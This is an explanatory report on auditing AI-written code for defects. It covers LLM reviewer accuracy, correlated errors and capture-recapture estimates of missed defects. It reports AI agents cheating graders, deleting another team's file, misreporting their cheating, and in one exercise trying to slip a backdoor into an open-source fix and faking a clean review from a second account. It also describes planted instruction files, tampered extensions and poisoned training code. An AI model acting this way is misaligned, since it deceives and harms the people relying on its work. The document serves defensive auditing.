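| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
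| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra caught about 60% of the wrong implementations but flagged correct ones at almost the same rate, so its flags did little to distinguish the two.

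The three strict models were much more lenient with their own code, whether or not it worked. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other agents', and rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct ones, compared with 45% to 61% of other agents'. Claude Opus 5.5 also accepted more of its own wrong code (91%) than of other agents' (75%). Four of the ten models showed no clear difference between their own code and others'.

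The layout of the conversation can't explain this, since every review began in a new conversation. Style might contribute. A model may also interpret an ambiguous request the same way each time, so code based on that interpretation would pass its review. If so, a new conversation won't help, but a clearer request might.

The test was harder than most audits. The agents had already submitted every wrong implementation as finished, often after their own tests had passed, so few obvious errors were left. Reviewers had to look for any departure from a specification, typically about 500 words long, whereas the hospital's reviewer has one rule to apply. Models also wrote and checked the specifications, and no person has reviewed them yet, so a few of the "wrong" implementations may be reasonable readings of an unclear request.

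### What one outside message adds

In the main part of BOBA-BENCH, agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. On average they completed 51% of the chains. When Cuadron and Gupta added a single message, "verification failed", after each failed request and allowed one attempt at repair, completion rose to 59%. The agents could evidently fix many mistakes they had not found on their own.

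More specific feedback helped more. In tests with two of the models, telling the model once which tests had failed helped about as much as telling it three times only that its code was wrong. The hospital's test with a silent policy service can provide this detail, so a developer should send the assistant the failing test and its output rather than ask it to look again. The developer should also rerun the old tests after each repair, because repairs raised the chance that a chain would break something that had worked by 3 to 9 points.

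False alarms did little harm in this set-up. When the researchers rejected correct submissions at random, the code still passed after about 98% of the needless repairs.

### Short programs with planted bugs

Model reviewers look far better in some experiments. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models short Python and Java programs with their requirements. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, they accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. Their fixes for the buggy programs they rejected passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

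The false-alarm rate looked much higher before Farrag checked whether the programs labeled correct actually were. Under the original scoring, the models rejected 20.3% of those programs when asked to explain and fix. But part of the benchmark's test code never ran its own checks, and 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels turned out to be defective. An auditor should likewise recheck flagged code that seems sound before counting the flag as a false alarm.

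The miss rate was 1% here and at least 40% in BOBA-BENCH, mostly because the material differed. A planted bug is a change to a short, otherwise correct program, and the reviewer can see everything relevant. The mistakes in BOBA-BENCH came from an agent misunderstanding or overlooking something in a whole project. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) similarly found that models did much worse on real pull requests than on synthetic tests. It also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed code better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, so price and size are poor guides for choosing a reviewer.

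The hospital's audit falls between the two, so neither miss rate can be assumed to apply to it. Its functions are short and it has a written rule, as in Farrag's experiment, but the assistant made these mistakes unprompted, and variant C is spread over three files.

### Reviewers that rewrite the code

A reviewer can also do damage. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review their own and each other's. The reviewer could not run anything and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. Hidden tests decided whether it worked:

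| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before and after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% → 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% → 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

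Review improved GPT-5.5's code whichever model did it, but it did not help Claude's code, and review by GPT-5.5 made Claude's code worse. The last two columns show that GPT-5.5 fixed as many of Claude's failures as Claude did, and that all the extra harm came from rewriting programs that already worked. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working sorted list with a different data structure that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues present the results as a question of which model should review which, but keeping reviewers from rewriting working programs may be a simpler remedy.

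In an audit, the reviewer should report a suspected defect and change the code only after a test or a person confirms the defect. The needless repairs in BOBA-BENCH were probably safer because the agents could run the code.

The experiment can't show whether a different model reviews code better than the model that wrote it. Claude was the stronger programmer of the two, so its success with GPT-5.5's code may come from skill rather than a fresh point of view. One fix also left the program's logic unchanged and only removed formatting marks that had kept the evaluator from reading the solution.

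### Whether a second model finds different mistakes

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, asked more directly whether two models cover more ground than one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 documents and programs, each with five planted errors. Reviewers then searched for these 150 errors in fresh sessions:

| Two reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
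| Both by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |

The 14-point gap is probably not due to chance, but it doesn't prove that variety was the cause. On the 29 items where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

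Song also reports problems with the data. Only ten of the 30 items were code, and on those Claude's reviews had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4's (40.7% against 37.2%). The original outputs of the Claude reviews no longer exist, and Song discarded one run of a related condition because its findings might not have been genuine model output. The items were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's first 30 reviews were in English, so the program that matched findings to errors, which relied partly on shared keywords, may have undercounted Claude's successes.

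Claude's F1 score here was 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced it, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewer also had different information in the two setups, so this doesn't contradict the results of Khullar and colleagues, but it does suggest that a fresh session helps only modestly.

In cross-model review, reviewers also sometimes falsely reported that a tool or feature in the code did not exist, probably because it was missing from their training data. An auditor can dismiss most of these reports by checking the documentation.

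### Greptile's comparison on real pull requests

Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, tested the same idea on real work. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, describes how the company collected 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by Codex, with about 1,500 verified review comments as the answer key. Each model reviewed every pull request three times. These are the shares of serious bugs they found:

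| Code written by | Found by Claude Opus 4.7 | Found by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Codex | 53.7% | 50.5% |

According to Caridad, both models find more bugs in the other's code than in their own. This is true of GPT-5.5, which found 62.0% of the bugs in Claude's code and 50.5% in its own, but not of Claude, which found 60.0% in its own code and 53.7% in GPT-5.5's. It is fairer to compare the two models on the same code, where they face the same bugs. The model that hadn't written the code did better in both cases, but only by 2.0 points on Claude's code and 3.2 points on GPT-5.5's.

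Greptile also sorted the bugs into eight categories. In six of them, the model whose code had the higher share of such bugs was also worse at finding them. Error handling, the category closest to the hospital's defect, made up 22.6% of the bugs in Codex's code and 18.4% in Claude's. GPT-5.5 found 55.2% of these bugs and Claude 59.4%. This is what one would expect if models overlook the same things when reviewing code as when writing it. But the differences are small, Caridad gives no margins of error, and Greptile has since built a feature that sends each pull request to a model that didn't write it.

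GPT-5.5 at first reported very few of the bugs because it posted only one or two comments per review. In one case, it described a deadlock (two processes each waiting for the other) in its reasoning but left it out of its review. Its recall recovered when Caridad asked for seven to ten comments. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its own reviewer, which developers can instruct to report only the most certain problems or as many as possible. An auditor therefore can't assume that code without comments has no bugs, which is another reason to require an explicit answer for each function.

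### How much a second reviewer adds

Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, which suggests that better models may not be more independent reviewers.

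Shared errors also distort how models grade each other. Kim and colleagues had some models grade the rest and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially models related to it, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same error.

Multiple-choice answers are not code reviews, and agreement on a wrong answer isn't the same as missing the same bug. But correlation has a direct effect on an audit. Suppose two reviewers miss a defect with probabilities m₁ and m₂, and their misses have correlation ρ. The chance that both miss it is:

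P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If each misses 40% of defects and the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28%. For the hospital's 38 faulty functions:

| Correlation between misses | Defects both reviewers miss | Expected number out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 6 |
| 0.31 | 23% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 11 |
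| 1 | 40% | 15 |

The value of 0.31 comes from Song's counts. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors in one review and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so both missed the same 65. Two independent reviewers with the same success rates would have missed about 54 of the same errors.

When two reviewers' errors are correlated, the second reviewer does worst on the defects the first missed, which is where the auditor most needs help. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches 60% of all defects but only 30% of those the first missed. An audit for one failure pattern may face a higher correlation than a general review because the defects share a root cause.

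### What a clean verdict is worth

Suppose 5% of functions are defective, and a reviewer catches 60% of the defects and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound functions. Out of 1,000 functions, 50 are defective and 950 are sound. The reviewer clears 20 of the defective ones and 855 of the sound ones. A function with a clean verdict then has a 20/875 chance of being defective, or 2.3%. In general, if d is the share of defective functions, c the share of defects the reviewer catches and f its false-alarm rate:

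P(defective | clean verdict) = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

If the reviewer catches only 20% of defects, it clears 40 defective functions along with the 855 sound ones. The risk that a cleared function is defective is then 40/895, or 4.5%, barely below the 5% the auditor started with. A reviewer that flags defective and sound code at the same rate leaves the risk at 5%. One that catches no defects but still flags 10% of sound code raises it to 5.5%.

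The same formula shows how far apart the published experiments are:

| Reviewer | Defects caught | False alarms | Risk after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models, short programs (Farrag) | 99.0% | 3.7% | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, finished code (Cuadron and Gupta) | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, finished code (Cuadron and Gupta) | 59.6% | 58.4% | 4.9% |

GPT-6 Astra caught about as many defects as the reviewer in the first example, but it marked so little sound code as clean that its clean verdict is almost useless.

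The risk remaining after review also depends on how many functions were defective to begin with. At the hospital, 38 of the 200 functions (19%) are defective. A reviewer that catches 60% of them with 10% false alarms would clear about 161 functions, of which about 15 (9.4%) would still be defective. That is far too many for code that handles access to patient records, so a person or a test should still check the cleared functions.

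A second clean verdict lowers the risk further, but again by less if the reviewers' misses are correlated. With the original 5% of functions defective, a function that two reviewers of this quality both pass has a 1.0% chance of being defective if their misses are independent, and a 1.8% chance if the correlation is 0.5. Both figures assume independent false alarms.

All of this depends on the reviewer's catch rate for this defect, which the auditor has to measure. The four known variants are too few for that, because a reviewer that catches only 47% of defects would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. Defects that another method has confirmed make a better sample, as long as the reviewer played no part in finding them. If the test with a silent policy service has exposed 20 faulty functions and the reviewer flags 12 of them, the reviewer's estimated catch rate is 60%, with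 a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. At the lower end of that range, one of the hospital's functions that the reviewer had passed would still have about a 14% chance of containing the defect.

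## What to accept from an assistant that may be tampered with or working against its users

A reviewer's results on known defects indicate how well it will find unknown ones only if it treats both alike. A reviewer with an ordinary blind spot treats them alike, but one that has been tampered with, or trained to hide poor work, may catch every defect in the test and still pass over a serious one in the codebase. Such a reviewer is a compromised assistant, meaning that its output can no longer be taken on trust. This is a more serious problem than a blind spot or leniency towards its own code.

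### Tampered extensions and instructions files

Developers often install an assistant as an extension, an add-on for their code editor. On 29 October 2026, a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor's *Security notice* says that at most 5,000 users were affected and that Anthropic did not develop the malicious copy. The copy was available for about 11 hours, according to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to another company, Fireworks, a cause that customers could not have discovered from their own files.

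Amazon had a similar incident in July 2025. An attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add malicious code to the Amazon Q assistant's extension, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the code reached customers but could not run because of a syntax error.

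An attacker can also plant an instructions file without changing the software. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding one in a customer's Downloads folder. It contained instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious package (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran but could not work out how the file had got there. In its own tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code.

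Installing malware is very different from writing access checks that fail open, but a file or extension that can make an assistant install software can also change the code it writes. A subtle change to the code would be harder to notice than an installation.

### Poisoned training code

An attacker could publish code with a deliberate flaw and hope that an AI company collects it as training data. A model trained on that code might reproduce the flaw, perhaps only when a request mentions a particular library. Reinstalling the assistant or deleting its instructions file would not remove this behavior, because it would be in the model's weights.

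A customer would struggle to tell this apart from an innocent habit, because ordinary programmers also publish access checks that fail open, and a model can learn from those without any attacker. Either way, the hospital would have to find and fix the same functions.

### Training that rewards passing the check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If a shortcut earns an undeserved high score, training strengthens it too. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Training could teach a model to write code that fails open. If the training environment has no working policy service, a function that grants access after an error may pass a test that a correct function fails.

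Models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with a test of cheating on ordinary agent tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

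Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These rates can help an auditor choose an assistant, but they don't measure how likely the assistant is to cheat in an audit, which is a different task.

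*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model that Anthropic researchers trained on 80 environments they knew it could cheat. The model learned to cheat and, in simulations, went on to more serious misconduct, including attacking outside systems to obtain an answer key. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misconduct would not raise its score. The researchers found no sign that it aimed to preserve itself or sabotage research.

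A model like this would be dangerous in an audit, though it has no particular aim of harming the hospital, because a false clean verdict might look like success. Asking it to "confirm that there are no more of these" reveals which answer the person wants. It is safer to ask for a separate result for each function and to make clear that finding a defect is a good outcome.

The auditor should also start each agent without access to earlier agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", so warning agents about a cheat is not enough.

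### Telling the causes apart

The best way to separate these causes is to repeat the original request many times under different conditions, on an isolated machine. If the assistant writes an access check that fails open in 16 of 20 attempts with the hospital's instructions file and in 15 of 20 without it, the file is probably not the cause. If the check failed open in only 2 of 20 attempts without the file, the file would be contributing to the failure, although a well-meaning developer could have written the line responsible. The version history may show who wrote it.

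| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Why the auditor may not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blind spot or missing rule | Several models make the mistake on a clean installation | The vendor may have withdrawn the model that wrote the code |
| Tampered instructions file | The mistake becomes rarer without the file | The file may have been outside the repository, and someone may have deleted it |
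| Tampered extension | The installed package differs from the official one | An update may have replaced it |
| Poisoned training code | One model makes the mistake, and only when a request contains a certain detail | The training data is rarely public, and nobody may know which detail to try |
| Learned cheating | The mistake is more common when the model can see a check it has to pass | The session logs may not show what the model could see |

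Adding the missing rule to the request is a poor way to tell which of these explanations is right. If the mistake then disappears, the rule may have filled a gap, or it may have overridden a tampered file or a bad habit.

The hospital can find evidence of local tampering if someone kept the files and logs, but it can't expect to have evidence about a model's training. Anthropic had far better access to its model than any customer, yet it acknowledges that its auditing before release did not reveal the severe misalignment it later identified while investigating security incidents. An auditor will often have to proceed without knowing the cause, and should therefore rely only on output that would be sound whichever explanation is right.

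### Why a defect report is easier to trust than a clean verdict

Suppose the assistant reports that `can_view_lab_result` grants access when the policy service doesn't respond, and supplies a test that fails. Anyone can run the test to check the report, so it doesn't matter who wrote it or why. A false report wastes some time, but a program can discard most false reports by running their tests before a person reads them.

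Although one failure would disprove a verdict that `can_view_lab_result` is sound, no single test can prove it, because the verdict covers every situation the function might have to handle. Anyone relying on the verdict has to trust that the reviewer looked carefully and reported what it found, so a compromised assistant can issue a false clean verdict at almost no risk.

Confirming the defects an assistant reports doesn't make it any safer to accept its verdict that other code is clean. If the assistant reports 21 defects and the auditor confirms them all, it may still have left out one in the prescription checks, and the 21 correct reports could make people less inclined to look there. Testing with planted defects has the same weakness if the assistant can recognise them, because it can report those and still leave out others.

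### Checks for each kind of output

An assistant produces more than reports and verdicts during an audit, and each kind of output needs its own check:

| Output | Check that makes it usable | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Defect report | A test shows the failure on the current code | Whether the assistant reported everything it found |
| Search query | A person reads it and runs it on known variants and their corrected versions | Which unknown variants it misses |
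| Test | It fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code | Situations that it never creates |
| Patch | A person reads every changed line, and tests the assistant has not seen pass | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Clean verdict | None, although a test can check the reason the assistant gives | Whether the code is sound |
| Explanation of its past behaviour | Logs, version history and repeated runs of the original request | Why the assistant acted as it did |

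**Defect reports.** The test that comes with a report is a program from a suspect source, so someone should read it first and run it on an isolated machine. The test might also fail for an unrelated reason, such as a misspelled name. The hospital can guard against this by running it again with a policy service that returns "deny". The function should then refuse access and the test should pass. If the test still fails, it isn't testing what the report describes.

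The greatest danger in a search query written by the assistant is its exclusions, because a compromised assistant could deliberately exclude relevant code and present this as routine noise reduction. The auditor should rerun the query without the exclusions and read the results they had removed.

The same assistant should not write both a patch and its only test. An assistant that has learned to satisfy checks could write a weak test as easily as a weak patch.

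A patch that fixes one defect may also introduce another. In a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent based on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by combining it with a working bug fix, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A test of the fix would have passed. The attempt failed because a person read the changes and warned the project. This is an extreme case, since the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, but reading the whole patch is a sensible precaution in ordinary cases too.

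**Clean verdicts.** The agent in that exercise also used a second account to post that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Two clean verdicts are little better evidence than one if they may come from the same source. The auditor can make a verdict more useful by asking for the reason behind it and testing that reason. If the assistant gives no testable reason, the auditor shouldn't use the verdict even to set the reading order, because a compromised assistant could use it to push a defective function to the end of the list.

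**Explanations of past behaviour.** An assistant's answer about whether it cut corners is unreliable. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat on some hacking tasks. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, so reading it can't replace checking what they did. An explanation can still suggest a cause to test, such as a line in the instructions file.

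### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a compiler can hide that it has been tampered with.

Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so each version compiles the next. Thompson gave a harmless example of what this allows. To make a compiler recognize the symbol `\v`, a programmer first writes its numerical code, 11, in the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the new executable already translates `\v` to 11. From then on, each executable passes the number to the next, although it no longer appears in the source.

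A malicious change can persist in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the login program and makes it accept a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces whenever someone compiles it.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs the executable and deletes both pieces from the source.

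Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong, but every new copy of either will be corrupt. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered with a method that uses a second, independent compiler. Call the suspect executable A, its source code S and the second compiler T. The method applies if A normally produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S. The auditor then does the following:

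1. Compile S with T, which gives a new compiler, B.
2. Compile S again with B, which gives another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will usually differ from A because T translates in its own way. But B and an untampered A come from the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce the same output from S. C should then be identical to A. If A contains hidden code that isn't in S, C will lack that code and won't match A.

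T can have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden code. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source and decide whether it contains malicious code.

### How far the answer carries over to language models

The assistant's extension is ordinary software, so comparing the installed package with a copy from the vendor's official channel works well. AWS also published the hash of the tampered Amazon Q version, so customers could identify it exactly.

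The model itself has no equivalent of S. Its training data and training program come closest, but companies rarely publish them in full, and repeating the training would be very expensive and probably wouldn't reproduce the same weights. A recurring fault in a model is like Thompson's hidden code, except that there is no clean source to recompile.

Comparing the text of two models' code doesn't work as a test for tampering either, because two honest models asked for `can_read_record` will usually write different functions. Even one model may write it differently from one run to the next. Turning off random sampling makes a model's output more repeatable, but a corrupted model would then repeat its corrupted answer.

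The auditor can instead run a differential test on both versions of `can_read_record`. But agreement between them is much weaker evidence than a match between compilers. Wheeler's method fails if both compilers contain the same hidden code, which is unlikely when separate teams wrote them. Language models from different companies, however, share many mistakes without anyone arranging it.

Part of the audit can still meet the requirement for identical output. If the assistant writes a Semgrep rule, the auditor can read the rule and run it with a separately installed copy of Semgrep on a clean machine. A compromised assistant can't change the matches after handing over the rule, but it can write a rule that misses something.

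### The case for using the assistant anyway

Most repeated AI defects are probably innocent. The experiments on recurring flaws repeatedly produced the same mistakes without an attacker, and if a hospital never wrote down its rule, that omission explains the defect more simply than sabotage does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public, which a model sorted into categories that can overlap. Overeagerness accounted for 43.4%, test tampering for 1.2% and hidden backdoors for 0.4%, or 15 reports. Nobody has verified these reports, and people can only report what they notice, so the share of hidden backdoors may be too low.

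Deliberate misconduct does happen. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code in experimental scenarios. Neither source gives a rate for everyday coding, but 44 known cases are few for tools in such wide use.

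Refusing the assistant's help also leaves defects unfound. Take the company with 20,000 functions, and suppose that 1,000 of them are defective. Its staff have about 208 hours, enough to read 2,500 functions at five minutes each. With an assistant that flags 10% of sound functions, the results might be:

| Approach | Functions people read | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant, functions chosen at random | 2,500 | 125 |
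| An honest assistant that flags 60% of defects | 2,500 | 600 |
| An assistant that conceals half of those | 2,200 | 300 |

Even the dishonest assistant more than doubles the number found, because people check every flag. It does harm only if the company assumes the 17,800 unflagged functions are clean. Refusing a suspect assistant often loses less than the table suggests, because a good search would improve on the random choice in the first row and a different model could replace the suspect one. But UK AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least once, so the auditor should ask for the same evidence from any replacement.

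A tampered extension is the exception. Its reports may be just as easy to check, but while producing them it can steal passwords or change files on the developer's machine. The hospital should keep a copy of the extension as evidence, remove it, replace every password and key that the machine could reach, and continue the audit from a clean installation on another computer.

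## Estimating how many instances remain and when to stop

An audit may be incomplete even when its searches stop finding new defects, because the remaining defects may be ones those searches can't detect. The hospital's Semgrep rule found 21 of the 40 defects, and rerunning it would not find the other 19.

People are also poor judges of how much they have missed. Lawyers have a similar problem when they must find every document relevant to a court case. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake high precision for high recall. In a later experiment, most searchers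 thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, when the average was 7%.

Language models tend to stop early when they audit a whole repository, and even when they audit a single file. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that in files with nine vulnerabilities, models typically found only three or four. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that had one and 39% in C files that had nine. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar et al.) calls this count bias. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a model's list of defects is complete.

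The hospital's 200 functions are few enough to read in full, so estimates matter more for larger codebases. In an invented example, an audit covers a hospital group's 40,000 functions using a structural search (method A) and a language model (method B). Together the methods flag 900 functions, and people confirm that 160 are defective. Of those 160, method A found 120, method B found 100, and 60 were found by both.

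### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then catching a second group. If half of the second group is marked, the first group was probably about half of the population. This method is called capture-recapture, and researchers at Bell Labs applied it to software inspections in the early 1990s.

In the audit, method B found 60 of the 120 defects that method A found, which is half. If method B is equally good at finding all the others, its 100 defects are half of the total, and the total is 200. In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each method found and m is the number that both found:

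N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 120 × 100 / 60 = 200

Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, derive this from probabilities. If the methods find each defect independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then n₁ should be about Np₁, n₂ about Np₂ and m about Np₁p₂, so n₁n₂/m is about N.

The same result appears in a table of who found what:

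| | Method B found it | Method B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Method A found it | 60 | 60 |
| Method A missed it | 40 | 60 × 40 / 60 = 40 |

The two methods have therefore missed an estimated 40 defects, and their combined recall is 160/200, or 80%.

When the overlap is small, the simple formula is unstable, and with no overlap it divides by zero. Chapman's correction avoids this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 121 × 101 / 61 − 1 = 199.3

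The correction makes little difference here because the overlap is large. The usual 95% interval around this estimate is about 177 to 221, which would mean 17 to 61 missed defects. That interval accounts only for chance and assumes that the two methods are independent.

### How shared blind spots distort the estimate

Suppose the code contains 100 more defects that neither method can detect, perhaps because the faulty setting is in a file that neither reads. The true total is then 300, but the three counts don't change, so the estimate is still 200. If the methods had been independent, they would have had only 120 × 100 / 300 = 40 defects in common. They have 60 in common because both can detect only the same 200 defects.

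Even a partial blind spot can make the estimate too low. Suppose a codebase has 100 easy defects, which each method finds 80% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each finds 20% of the time. Each method finds 80 + 20 = 100 defects, and both find 64 + 4 = 68 of the same ones. The formula gives a total of 147. Together the methods have found 132 defects, so the auditor would expect 15 more when 68 actually remain.

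An estimate of what remains can be badly wrong without any warning, as Theodoro (2026) shows in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. The paper estimates how many actions AI agents took, including those missing from every log. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. When the estimate used only those two logs, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. The estimates were 54 actions too low on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, yet the typical interval was less than four actions wide.

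When Theodoro added a record of the system's final state, which the outages did not affect, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs Theodoro excluded for technical problems are counted as failures. A bad estimate looks the same as a good one, so the auditor has to ask beforehand what could cause both methods to miss the same defect.

Two language models may be a poor pair because they often miss the same defects. A model and a static analyser may be better. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells such an analyser, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws that the analyser had reported but none of the type validation flaws. Methods with different strengths can also distort the estimate. If each tends to find defects that the other misses, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total is too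 high, which is safer than one that is too low.

The auditor also has to recognise when two reports describe the same defect. For variant C, one method might report the helper `ask_or_default` and the other the function `can_edit_prescription`. If the auditor failed to match ten of the 60 shared defects, the overlap would fall to 50 and the estimated total would rise to 240. Matching different defects by mistake would raise the overlap and lower the estimate. Theodoro found that matching records by an exact identifier worked much better than matching them by what the action had done. Auditors can do something similar by agreeing on one location for each defect, such as the function that grants access.

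### Tests on software inspections

Researchers have tested these formulas on documents with a known number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* used requirements documents that professionals at NASA inspected in 1994 and 1995. Before the inspection, the researchers put 15 to 29 real defects back into each document. Its writers had made these defects while drafting it, or people had found them later in development.

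With two inspectors, the simple formula typically gave a total 45% below the true one, and with three, 34% below. The researchers wanted a typical error under 20% and no wild estimates, and no formula met that standard with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best results came from formulas that allow for some defects being harder to find than others. Scaling up the simple formula's estimates to correct for the usual shortfall doesn't solve the problem, because with two inspectors it tripled their variance.

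Briand and colleagues report that, on the NASA documents alone, the simple formula never overestimated the total for any pair of inspectors. It gave no total for 29% of the pairs, which happens when two inspectors find nothing in common. Some of the more complex formulas were usually closer, but one occasionally gave a total about four times the true number.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) studied defects that student developers had made during a project. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated inspections of code with 30 defects and recommended Chapman's estimator for two inspectors. In the simulation, some defects were harder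 to find than others, but the inspectors had no other tendency to miss the same ones, so the estimator may be less accurate in real audits.

Most of this research is about people reading documents, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that the field needed more experience using the methods in practice. Still, the methods underestimate often enough that an auditor should treat the estimate of 40 missed defects as low.

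### Random sampling of unflagged code

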